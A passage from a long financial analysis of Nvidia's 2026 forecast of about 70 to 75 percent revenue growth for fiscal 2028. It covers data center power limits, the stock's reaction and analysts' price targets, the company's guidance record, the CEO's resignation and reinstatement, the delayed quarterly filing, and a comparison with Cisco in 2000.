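The forecast still implies more electricity use than some official projections seem to allow. The International Energy Agency expects AI data centers' power demand to double by 2030, adding about as much as Great Britain uses (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Great Britain uses roughly 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 34 gigawatts. If the equipment Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028 runs at 70 percent of its rated power, it will draw about 13 gigawatts, nearly 40 percent of that increase. Either the agency's projection is too low, or growth will slow sharply after 2027, or much of the new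 equipment will replace old equipment or sit unused until power is available.

Morales also reports 93 large sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Some of that is already running, and the rest will open over several years, so these sites alone could not house all of 2027's chips. Smaller sites get less attention than giant campuses, but by Liang's figures, nearly three-quarters of AI computing is outside the largest sites.

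Neoclouds are expected to grow from 3 to 8 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and the forecast implies another especially steep increase after that. If ACIE keeps its share of about 45 percent of data center sales, its customers will have to install 8 or 9 gigawatts of equipment in fiscal 2028. Neoclouds buy most of this equipment, so they would have to nearly double their capacity again, with less money and experience than the hyperscalers.

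### Could delivered chips sit idle?

Some of Nvidia's customers are probably already short of power. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's biggest problem had become a lack of power and of finished buildings near it, rather than a shortage of chips, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. Because customers often have to secure sites two or three years ahead, most sites for fiscal 2028 had to be under way by 2025 or early 2026, and a company short of power for 2027 has few quick remedies.

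In September, the critic Ed Zitron (2026) made a much stronger claim in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimating that more than $200 billion of GPUs were sitting in warehouses. At Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt, that is 8 gigawatts of equipment, or everything Nvidia had sold to data centers in the previous seven or eight months. Some delay is normal because server makers have to assemble and ship the racks and customers have to install them. At the July quarter's rate of sales, a three-month delay would account for about $90 billion of the total.

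Zitron's figure therefore requires typical delays of more than seven months. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 gigawatts that neoclouds were adding in 2026, and with Kerravala's report that hyperscalers needed about two months to put Grace Blackwell racks into production and one month for Vera Rubin, although those times may start only when a building is ready. Kress's statement that Nvidia's chips are "fully utilized across every cloud" does not refute Zitron, since it describes chips that clouds have switched on. Rising rental prices do not refute him either, since prices would also be expected to rise if many chips had no power. Zitron is probably right that some equipment is waiting, but likely well below $200 billion worth.

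Power grids are the most likely cause of longer delays. In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, secured 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity than its reliability target for the year starting in June 2027, which overlaps with eight months of Nvidia's fiscal 2028. Local opposition is growing too. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area.

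Customers have strong reasons to find power anyway. Foxconn put the electricity bill for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at $1.3 billion a year, while $40 billion of Nvidia equipment, spread over five years, costs $8 billion a year whether it runs or not. A company would rather pay double for electricity than leave the chips idle, so many developers install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Customers can also replace older chips in existing buildings, which would roughly double or triple the computing power from the same electricity. The shortage has discouraged this so far because old chips still earn good rents. Many older buildings also lack the liquid cooling that Vera Rubin needs.

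Idle chips would reduce Nvidia's revenue only after a delay, because it records revenue when it delivers equipment, not when the customer switches it on. A hyperscaler with a warehouse full of idle chips in the summer of 2027 might still accept those it had already ordered, then order fewer for 2028. Neoclouds would lose money sooner, since they can't rent out chips that have no power but still have to repay their lenders.

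## How the stock market responded

Before the August report, Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 12 percent from their May peak, according to Singh and Ajmera of Reuters. Axios reported that they had fallen for seven trading days in a row up to the Monday of that week. Other chip stocks had done better.

### A dip, then a jump

Nvidia published its results on 26 August after the stock market had closed, but investors could still buy and sell the shares in extended trading. Rooprai and colleagues reported that the price fell by a little over 1 percent, even though revenue for the quarter was $4 billion above the analysts' average estimate. The price began to rise after Kress gave the 70 percent forecast on the call. Axios reported a gain of 4.4 percent that evening, and Rooprai and colleagues reported nearly 5 percent.

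By the next morning, the gain was about 6 percent. The shares closed on 27 August at $227.98, up 8.7 percent. Kumar's *Nvidia Shares Surge 9% After Forecasting 70% Sales Growth* described it as their strongest day since April 2025. The rise added about $442 billion to Nvidia's market value, bringing it to roughly $5.5 trillion. The price was still about 4 percent below the May peak.

The order of events makes the forecast the most likely cause of the share price rise. Kress also warned on the call that margins would fall, but the growth forecast outweighed that warning, according to the headline of *NVIDIA Surges 6% as a 70% Growth Forecast Overrides a Memory Margin* (Moadel, 2026). Reports that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, appeared at about the same time, but the $12.9 billion price was too small to matter much to a company of Nvidia's size.

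Other chipmakers rose less. Broadcom gained 4.5 percent and Intel 4.4 percent, according to *엔비디아 호실적에 뉴욕증시 일제히 상승…나스닥 1.57%↑* (정, 2026), and the PHLX index of US-listed chip companies gained 2.3 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026) reported that power producers also benefited. James West of Melius Research explained, "Powered land is now the binding constraint to AI."

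The S&P 500 rose 0.7 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 1.6 percent, but ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell. Nvidia probably makes up 7 or 8 percent of the S&P 500, so its rise would account for most of the index's gain. Technology was the only sector to rise, helped also by Salesforce, which jumped 22.6 percent after raising its own forecast.

Some strategists were cautious even that day. Lale Akoner of the trading platform eToro thought that the results showed no sign of demand drying up, but that growth was becoming more expensive and more dependent on capital, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达暴涨近9%点燃AI行情，沃什讲话接棒成市场焦点* (2026).

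### Price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. At least 13 firms raised their price targets for Nvidia, according to 财联社's *英伟达牛市重启？分析师喊出550美元“最乐观目标价”* (2026). The table also draws on 金融界's *大行评级丨大摩：上调英伟达目标价至300美元，行业首选* (2026) for Morgan Stanley and on *Nvidia Aktie* (2026) for JPMorgan and RBC.

| Firm | Old target | New target | Increase |
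|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $288 | $300 | 4 percent |
| Melius Research | $400 | $420 | 5 percent |
| RBC | $300 | $330 | 10 percent |
| JPMorgan | $280 | $320 | 14 percent |
| Rosenblatt | $325 | $390 | 20 percent |
| Bernstein | $315 | $400 | 27 percent |
| Raymond James | $352 | $550 | 56 percent |

财联社 also gives $515 for Raymond James, but its statement that the target implied a gain of about 140 percent only fits $550.

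Morgan Stanley raised its price target by only $12, although it called the shares very cheap and adopted Nvidia's growth forecast in full. It had expected revenue to grow 52 percent in fiscal 2028. After the call, it forecast growth of 70 percent, to $690.2 billion from $406.0 billion the year before, and earnings of $15.01 a share, up from $9.21. It also published a range for the share price, from $160 if things went very badly to $350 if they went very well. The shares fell below $160 less than three months later.

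### Why the price rose less than expected profit

A share price equals the company's expected profit per share times a multiple, which is the number of dollars investors will pay for each dollar of that profit. News moves the price by changing the expected profit or the multiple. Results that match what investors already hoped for change neither, so Nvidia's shares could slip even though its results beat the published estimates.

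The forecast changed expected profit a great deal. The table compares the analysts' estimate for fiscal 2028 before the call with Nvidia's forecast, assuming that research, administration and other running costs take 9 percent of revenue in both cases:

| Fiscal 2028 | Before the call | After the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $570 billion | $686 billion | up 20 percent |
| Gross margin | 75 percent | 72.5 percent | down 2.5 points |
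| Operating profit | $376 billion | $436 billion | up 16 percent |
| Share price | about $210 | $228 | up 8.7 percent |
| Market value ÷ operating profit | 13.5 | 12.6 | down 6 percent |

If running costs did not grow with sales, operating profit would be up by about 19 percent. Whether or not they did, the share price rose about half as much as expected profit, so the ratio of price to expected profit fell.

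Investors may have doubted the forecast. If they gave it a 55 percent chance of coming true and expected the old estimates to hold otherwise, their expected profit would rise by about 8.7 percent, the same as the rise in the share price. One reason for doubt was Nvidia's practice of helping customers pay for its products.

Alternatively, investors may have expected more than the analysts did. Suppose they were already counting on revenue of about $607 billion, or growth of 53 percent, one point more than Morgan Stanley had been predicting. The forecast would then have raised expected profit by exactly as much as the share price rose. This explanation doesn't require investors to have distrusted Nvidia, and it fits the dip after the written results. The seven losing days are harder to explain this way, unless investors were hopeful about the next year and nervous about the years after.

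Such nerves would also explain why Nvidia's shares were priced low relative to its earnings. Singh and Ajmera reported that Nvidia traded at 17.9 times its forward earnings (the profit analysts expect, usually over the next twelve months), compared with 37.2 times for AMD and 46.2 times for Intel. Investors pay a high multiple when they expect profit to keep growing for a long time, or when current profit is unusually low, as Intel's probably was. Nvidia was growing faster than most large companies ever have, so its trading at about half the multiple of AMD, its closest rival, suggests that investors didn't expect its profits to last.

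An 8.7 percent rise was still large compared with one year's extra profit. The additional $60 billion of operating profit would be roughly $50 billion after tax, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's market value. The shares should have risen by about 1 percent if investors expected the gain to vanish after January 2028, and by about 16 percent if they expected profit in every later year to be higher by the same proportion. The actual rise was about halfway between these figures.

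One day's share price isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. High expectations probably account for most of the gap on 27 August, because at least one prominent analyst had already forecast growth close to the rate needed. The shares' performance in the autumn is better evidence about the later years.

### From the October record to December

The enthusiasm lasted about six weeks. Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October, at a price that can be worked out from two articles. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) gives a close of $162.85 on 13 November, after a fall of 2 percent that day. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) puts the previous day's close 30.5 percent below the record, which must therefore have been about $239. That was barely above the May peak. The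 other approximate prices below come from similar arithmetic:

| Close | Share price | Compared with 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August, before the forecast | about $210 | – |
| 27 August | $227.98 | up 9 percent |
| 6 October, the record | about $239 | up 14 percent |
| 6 November, the day after the sell-off | about $187 | down 11 percent |
| 12 November, Huang's resignation announced | about $166 | down 21 percent |
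| 16 November, the day before results | about $156 | down 26 percent |
| 3 December | about $151 | down 28 percent |
| 4 December | about $139 | down 34 percent |

On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI and whether the spending would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. By the next day's close, Nvidia's stock had fallen 22 percent in a month and lost all of its gain from the forecast.

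Nvidia's shares fell 12.75 percent the following week, while the S&P 500 gained 2.5 percent and the Nasdaq 2.3 percent. On 8 November, the board said it had opened an investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, but that it had no reason to believe Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation four days later, and the shares fell as much as 14 percent before recovering some of the loss, according to *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test* (Revell, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Bernstein halved its price target for the stock.

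Two days before the announcement, CNBC's Investing Club lowered its rating on Nvidia's shares to the equivalent of "hold". It planned to buy shares in AMD, which it thought could take some of the GPU market.

On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue well above its guidance and raised the growth forecast to about 75 percent. This time the shares made no lasting gain. They fell from about $156 at the previous day's close to about $151 by 3 December, even though Huang had returned and Kress had repeated the forecast two days earlier. Chip stocks in general were falling. The PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

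The next day, 4 December, Nvidia fell another 7.8 percent. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) and other reports gave several causes:

- The news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss that day's deadline for its quarterly report. Nvidia confirmed the delay in a notice that disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls, meaning a flaw serious enough to let a significant accounting error through. It had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).
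- Senators had questioned Huang the day before about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.
- OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target for the quarter.

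The OpenAI news was probably the main cause of the losses, since companies with no filing problem fell just as far. AMD lost 8 percent, Broadcom 7.9 percent and CoreWeave 12.2 percent, according to KTBB's *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (2026), and Oracle, which has a very large contract with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15 percent to a loss of 7 percent. Tokyo closes before New York opens, so this happened before Semafor's report. Even so, more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell.

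The December prices depend on a midday quotation of $139.58 in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8% as It Is Expected to Miss Its 10-Q* (Faisal, 2026). The same article repeats an estimate that an early fall of 8 percent wiped out $330 billion, which implies a price of about $170 the day before. The quotation is more specific and probably right. If the estimate is closer, the shares did recover somewhat after the November results.

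### What investors were worried about

Nvidia's own troubles explain only part of the decline. Its shares fell about 37 percent from their record to 3 December. If they had fallen by a quarter, like the PHLX index, they would have been at about $179 instead of $151, so roughly two-thirds of the loss was shared with other chip companies. The remaining third is about as much as Nvidia lost relative to the Nasdaq in the week Huang resigned. The split is rough because the dates don't quite match and Nvidia is itself in the PHLX index. Huang's return also did not lift the price, though by then the investigation and the Senate hearing had given investors other reasons to stay away.

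The larger, shared part of the fall happened while forecasts of Nvidia's profit were rising, so it must have come from a drop in the price-to-earnings multiple. On 27 August, investors paid 15.2 times the $15.01 a share that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to earn in fiscal 2028. The November forecast implies about 7.5 percent more revenue than Morgan Stanley had assumed, which at the same margins would raise earnings to about $16.14 a share. At a share price of $139, investors were paying 8.6 times that.

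Doubts about the forecast probably don't explain the $139 share price on their own. If investors were still willing to pay 15.2 times earnings, that price would mean they expected earnings of only $9.14 a share in fiscal 2028, slightly less than Morgan Stanley's estimate for fiscal 2027. Few investors can have expected no growth in fiscal 2028, which was two months away, when Nvidia was forecasting 75 percent and had just beaten its guidance by almost $8 billion.

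Fear about what happens after January 2028 is a more plausible explanation. A standard formula gives an idea of its size. If profit grows at a steady rate g forever, and investors want a yearly return of r, then:

price ÷ profit = 1 ÷ (r − g)

If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, a multiple of 15.2 means they expect profit to grow by 3.4 percent a year after fiscal 2028, and a multiple of 8.6 means they expect it to shrink by 1.6 percent a year. Profit won't change that smoothly. The lower multiple could equally mean that investors expect two more good years followed by a collapse.

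Rising interest rates also lower multiples, because investors can earn more from safe bonds and so want a higher return from shares. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again that month. But for rates to explain the whole change, r would have needed to rise by five percentage points in just over three months. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.02 percent on 4 December, so it can't have risen by nearly that much.

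OpenAI's flat revenue matters more for the years after fiscal 2028 than for fiscal 2028 itself, when customers' existing orders should support much of Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been flat for only two months, and at $50 billion it is still more than twice what it was at the end of 2025. But Nvidia expects the labs it supports to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, and its guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site mostly start after that year. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat, Nvidia could lose orders and have to pay on its guarantees in the same years.

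## How reliable the forecast is

By November 2026, Nvidia had beaten its own quarterly guidance 17 times in a row. Its full-year outlooks have a worse record, since revenue fell short of those it gave in 2011 and 2019.

### The quarterly record

The table compares the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance with the revenue it later reported. Nvidia published the $65 billion figure, for example, with its November 2025 results.

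| Quarter ended | Midpoint of guidance | Actual revenue | Amount above guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $37.5 billion | $39.3 billion | 4.9 percent |
| April 2025 | $43.0 billion | $44.1 billion | 2.5 percent |
| July 2025 | $45.0 billion | $46.7 billion | 3.9 percent |
| October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | 5.6 percent |
| January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | 4.8 percent |
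| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6 percent |
| July 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion | 5.7 percent |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.3 percent |

Nvidia gave a range of 2 percent either side of the midpoint each time, and revenue finished above the top of the range in all eight quarters. A company that forecast its best estimate would sometimes fall short, so Nvidia evidently picks a number it is almost sure to reach. On average, it has exceeded that number by about 5 percent. It exceeded its forecast even in the April 2025 quarter, when export controls stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20 chips. The largest margin in the run was 23 percent, in the July 2023 quarter, just after spending on AI took off.

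Nvidia last fell short of its own revenue forecast in the July quarter of 2022. That May, more than three weeks into the quarter, it forecast $8.1 billion. Revenue came to $6.7 billion, 17 percent less, because gaming sales fell 44 percent from the quarter before. Nvidia had missed by about the same percentage in the January quarter of 2019, when it forecast $2.7 billion and took in $2.2 billion. Both misses followed the end of a boom in cryptocurrency mining.

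The 2022 miss is a reason to doubt a forecast that treats supply as the only limit. In August 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Huang told analysts that he expected supply to limit Nvidia for most of the following year. Less than twelve months later, the company had more gaming chips than it could sell. Its data center sales still grew 61 percent year over year in that quarter, so the episode is not evidence of weak demand for AI equipment. But it shows that a shortage can end suddenly, and that Nvidia did not foresee the end of this one.

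### Why good quarters prove little about a year

Kress usually gives quarterly guidance when the quarter is about a third over. Customers have already placed their orders, and because a rack takes eight to ten months to make, most of the equipment is well into production. Quarterly guidance is therefore close to a delivery schedule. By contrast, Kress first gave the fiscal 2028 forecast more than five months before the year began and 17 months before it ended, when Nvidia had not yet ordered some of the parts.

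Small errors also add up over a year. Nvidia expects $130 billion in the January quarter of 2027, which has 14 weeks. That is about $121 billion for a normal 13-week quarter. The table shows what happens to fiscal 2028 at different rates of growth from there:

| Growth each quarter | Fiscal 2028 revenue | Growth for the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $483 billion | 14 percent |
| 8 percent | $587 billion | 39 percent |
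| 13 percent | $662 billion | 56 percent |
| 18 percent | $743 billion | 75 percent |
| 23 percent | $832 billion | 96 percent |

Nvidia has to grow by about 18 percent a quarter to meet the November forecast. If it grows by 13 percent a quarter instead, it will miss the forecast by nearly 20 percentage points. A five-point shortfall in a single quarter, however, would not be unusual for Nvidia.

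Accuracy about the current year can be a poor reason to trust a forecaster's view of later years, as Morningstar's record on Nvidia shows. In November 2023, Morningstar estimated Nvidia's data center revenue at $46 billion for the fiscal year then ending and projected $100 billion for fiscal 2028. The first figure was only 3 percent too low. The second was much too low, since Nvidia passed it in fiscal 2025, three years early, and its latest forecast implies about $690 billion.

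Nvidia's habit of caution is still some reason to trust the forecast. Kress has been finance chief since September 2013, as NVIDIA noted in November, so the whole record in the table falls within her tenure. If she left the same 5 percent cushion in the annual forecast, fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $778 billion. But Nvidia also missed its guidance under her in 2019 and 2022, and its outlook for fiscal 2020 proved too high. The cushion covers ordinary variation in deliveries, but it was far too small when demand dropped.

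### The November forecast

Wheatley reported that investors wondered before the 17 November results whether Nvidia would drop the 70 percent forecast. Kress raised it to about 75 percent and forecast $130 billion for the January quarter, above the $125.1 billion analysts had expected.

The forecast still came without a dollar figure, but by now three of the four quarters in the base year were known. In billions of dollars, fiscal 2028 revenue would be:

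(81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130) × 1.75 = 741

(Rounding the base to $424 billion first gives $742 billion.) Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, described the change as an increase of tens of billions of dollars. Measured from the $686 billion implied in August, it is $55 billion, and most of that comes from the base:

| | Fiscal 2027 revenue | Growth | Fiscal 2028 revenue |
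|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | $403.5 billion | 70 percent | $686 billion |
| August growth rate on the November base | $423.6 billion | 70 percent | $720 billion |
| November forecast | $423.6 billion | 75 percent | $741 billion |

The larger base accounts for $34 billion of the increase and the higher rate for $21 billion. With Fortune's August figure of $690 billion to $700 billion as the starting point, the total increase is $41 billion to $51 billion, and the higher rate accounts for 40 to 50 percent of it. According to EconoTimes, Kress said on 1 December that the new growth rate applied to a higher base.

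Part of the increase in the base is still a forecast. Nvidia has already earned $7.8 billion of it, the amount by which October-quarter revenue beat the August guidance. The other $12 billion or so depends on the January quarter, for which Nvidia gave a range of $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. Across that range, 75 percent growth would put revenue between $734 billion and $748 billion.

Because the forecast is stated only as a percentage, the revenue needed to meet it depends on fiscal 2027 revenue. If Nvidia beats its January guidance by the usual 5 percent, fiscal 2027 revenue rises to $430 billion, and 75 percent growth then requires $753 billion in fiscal 2028. If fiscal 2028 revenue were $741 billion, as Nvidia expected in November, growth would be 72 percent and the company would appear to miss its forecast. Fiscal 2027 also has a 53rd week, so 75 percent annual growth requires 78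 percent growth in average weekly revenue.

Nvidia's guidance for the January quarter implies slower growth than the forecast for the following year requires. Revenue per week would rise about 4 percent from the October quarter, or 9 to 10 percent if Nvidia exceeds its guidance by the usual margin. Even that would be its slowest growth since the July quarter of 2025. To meet the forecast, growth would then have to rise to 16 to 18 percent a quarter. Some acceleration can be expected, since new prices take effect in February and suppliers should be delivering more parts for Vera Rubin. Even so, the November revision made the forecast depend more on the later quarters.

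### Huang's resignation and return

Kress raised the forecast five days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. On 11 November, news outlets reported that the board was preparing to remove him. Nvidia announced on the 12th that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The company made Kress interim chief executive while she remained finance chief, and appointed Harvey Jones, a longtime technology executive, as its first chair.

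On the November call, Jones attributed the resignation to personal conduct that had broken Nvidia's own rules, Kerravala reported. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, news reports had described a series of affairs, one of them with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. Jones also said that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

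The board brought Huang back within a week. Sources give two dates for his return because the board made its decision on Sunday, 22 November, as EconoTimes found in Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company announced it on Monday. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous. The board had consulted senior US officials and was confident that Huang posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors will complete its investigation, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer.

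Kerravala thought that Nvidia had made a convincing case that it could operate without its founder. He acknowledged that the October quarter's results could not settle the matter, because the quarter closed before Huang left, so he relied on the higher guidance instead. The guidance is weak evidence, because five days is too short for a change of chief executive to affect orders, and an interim chief executive has an obvious reason to sound confident after a shock to the company. But she also had a strong reason to be careful. The Securities and Exchange Commission was already looking into whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Nolan cites, so inflating the forecast would have been reckless.

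Kress gave the forecast in August, raised it as interim chief executive in November and repeated it on 1 December, after Huang's return. Production plans for fiscal 2028 were also largely in place before these events. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and Nvidia has set its product plans through Feynman, the generation due in 2028.

Huang matters more to the part of the forecast that depends on Nvidia's financial help for AI labs. The labs it supports should provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Nolan reported that some investors had worried this support would weaken or collapse without him. Nvidia's shares were up about 34 percent at midday on the day he returned, after falling sharply the week before. His return makes Nvidia less likely to withdraw the support suddenly, but the investigation could still lead to his departure.

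### The missing quarterly report

Nvidia did not file its Form 10-Q on the day of its results in November 2026. On 17 November, it said only that the report would follow "in the coming weeks" and published unaudited supplementary figures instead. The last such delay was in May 2024, when Nvidia filed a week later, according to *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) from footnoted*, a newsletter about company filings.

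At the UBS conference on 1 December, Kress said that Nvidia still expected to file on time (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). She also repeated the 75 percent forecast. Nvidia missed the filing deadline three days later. The two statements are hardly comparable, since the filing depended on lawyers and a board committee and the forecast depends on factories and customers. Still, she was wrong about something only three days away, and the investigation that caused the delay is not over.

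Nvidia had not filed its quarterly report (10-Q) by 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). It expected to finish the report within the five-day extension, which ends on 9 December, and a report filed by then legally counts as on time.

In a notice filed on 4 December, Nvidia blamed senior managers for setting a poor example and for not disclosing relationships that its rules obliged them to report. Staff who received earlier complaints about a former executive did not pass them on to the right people. The board's audit committee decided that investors should no longer rely on management's favorable assessment of the company's financial controls in the last annual report, or on the auditor PricewaterhouseCoopers' opinion of those controls.

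This judgment concerns the checks on Nvidia's accounts, and Nvidia has not withdrawn the accounts themselves. It said it knew of no misstatement in them, and it had not announced a restatement. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson told MarketWatch that this appeared to remove the bigger risk (*Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*, 2026).

Luria may be right about past revenue, but Nvidia is also re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and whether they affect its accounts. Separately, the notice values transactions linked to Megaspeed at roughly $13.3 billion over 2024 and 2025, though Nvidia's records do not show whether all of them went through. The full amount would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's combined revenue for fiscal 2025 and 2026. If such sales broke the rules, the main effect on the forecast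 would be the loss of similar future sales.

Nvidia's earlier filing trouble had little to do with its sales. In 2006, a review of how it had dated stock options delayed a quarterly report by several weeks and put the company at risk of removal from Nasdaq, according to MarketWatch. Nvidia then had to correct three years of accounts for the cost of employees' stock options. Its revenue still grew by 29 percent that fiscal year.

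### How rare such growth is

Nvidia's revenue has grown as follows since fiscal 2023:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | 0 percent | $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | 126 percent | $34 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | 114 percent | $70 billion |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | 65 percent | $85 billion |
| 2027, with January guidance | $423.6 billion | 96 percent | $208 billion |
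| 2028, November forecast | $741 billion | 75 percent | $318 billion |

If the forecast comes true, Nvidia's revenue will have grown more than 27-fold in five years. Its fiscal 2028 revenue would exceed the 2025 revenue of either Amazon or Walmart, the two largest US companies by sales.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) studied several decades of results from US companies. It found that companies with fast-growing profits kept up the pace no more often than chance predicts, though sales growth was somewhat more persistent. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic and were little help in identifying which companies would grow. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) found that as companies get larger, their average growth falls and very high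 growth rates become much rarer.

Few companies have had revenue above $400 billion, and none seems to have grown by 75 percent from that level. The oil company Saudi Aramco came closest in 2022, when its revenue rose about 50 percent, from $400 billion to $604 billion, because oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Amazon's revenue grew 38 percent in 2020, to $386 billion, because the pandemic moved shopping online. Neither company grew nearly as fast the next year.

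A crude estimate from base rates assumes that a very large company normally grows by 6 percent a year, and that a third of any growth above that carries over to the next year. After growth of 96 percent, Nvidia would then grow by 36 percent in fiscal 2028, just over half of the 70 percent it forecast.

But the same rule would have done badly for Nvidia in the past:

| Fiscal year | Growth the rule predicts | Actual growth |
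|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 46 percent | 114 percent |
| 2026 | 42 percent | 65 percent |
| 2027 | 26 percent | 96 percent, with January guidance |

The base rate, which is the average growth of other large companies, was too low every time, by 23 to 70 percentage points. Base rates are most useful when little else is known about a company. For fiscal 2028, Nvidia has purchase orders, supplier contracts and a list of data centers under construction, all of which are better evidence than the base rate.

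That information covers little beyond January 2028. Growth of 75 percent in fiscal 2029 would take revenue to about $1.3 trillion, as much as Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend on everything in 2027. The research on growth is therefore a weak objection to this forecast, but a much stronger one to extending it by another year or two.

### Cisco in 2000

Cisco made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company. That November, it reported quarterly revenue of $6.5 billion, up 66 percent from a year earlier. It expected revenue to grow by more than 50 percent in the fiscal year ending in July 2001. In early December, its chief executive, John Chambers, told analysts he had never been more optimistic about the industry or the company.

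Cisco had reasons for confidence similar to Nvidia's. Cisco's revenue had grown every quarter for a decade. Its computer systems were famous for letting managers see orders daily and close the accounts within a day. Parts were scarce and customers were waiting for deliveries, so Cisco promised its suppliers large purchases in advance.

Cisco's revenue rose slightly to $6.7 billion in the January quarter, then fell 30 percent to $4.7 billion in the April quarter and further to $4.3 billion in the July quarter. Telephone companies and internet start-ups had run out of money at about the same time. Some customers had also placed duplicate orders, which they canceled once deliveries sped up. Cisco took a charge of about $2.2 billion for parts it no longer expected to use, and cut thousands of jobs. Chambers compared the downturn to a hundred-year flood.

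Cisco's revenue grew 18 percent for the full year, to $22.3 billion. Growth of 50 percent would have brought it to $28.4 billion. The forecast had looked accurate for half the year, since revenue in the first six months was 60 percent higher than a year earlier.

The two cases compare as follows:

| | Cisco, November 2000 | Nvidia, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly growth on a year earlier | 66 percent | 103 percent |
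| Growth forecast | More than 50 percent | About 75 percent |
| When the forecast year began | More than three months earlier | Eleven weeks later |
| Supply | Short of parts | Short of memory and other parts |
| Help for customers | Loans | Mostly shares and guarantees |
| Customers who depended on new investment | Internet and telephone start-ups | AI labs and many neoclouds |
| Customers with large profits | Established businesses and telephone companies | Hyperscalers |

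The most worrying similarity between Nvidia and Cisco is the combination of scarce parts, advance purchases and customers who rely on outside money. Cisco's managers saw strong orders because their customers had been able to raise capital a few months earlier. Better data on orders didn't help, because the orders were misleading. Nvidia's information about its customers' plans has the same weakness if those plans depend on money the customers have yet to raise.

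Nvidia has some advantages. Abandoning a half-finished data center is much harder than canceling an order for routers, and Nvidia's largest customers are more profitable than the telephone companies were, many of which had borrowed heavily.

Other differences are reasons to trust Nvidia's forecast less. Nvidia gave its forecast much earlier relative to the year it covers than Cisco did, and it expects faster growth from a base more than 20 times as large. It also depends on fewer customers. Cisco sold to thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas a change of plan at one or two hyperscalers could noticeably change Nvidia's revenue for the year.

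The effect of a similar slump on the forecast depends on when it starts. The table assumes that Nvidia grows by 18 percent a quarter until its sales fall by 30 percent, as Cisco's did, and then follow the path Cisco's took in later quarters:

| Quarter in which sales fall 30 percent | Fiscal 2028 growth |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | 1 percent |
| October 2027 | 26 percent |
| January 2028 | 53 percent |

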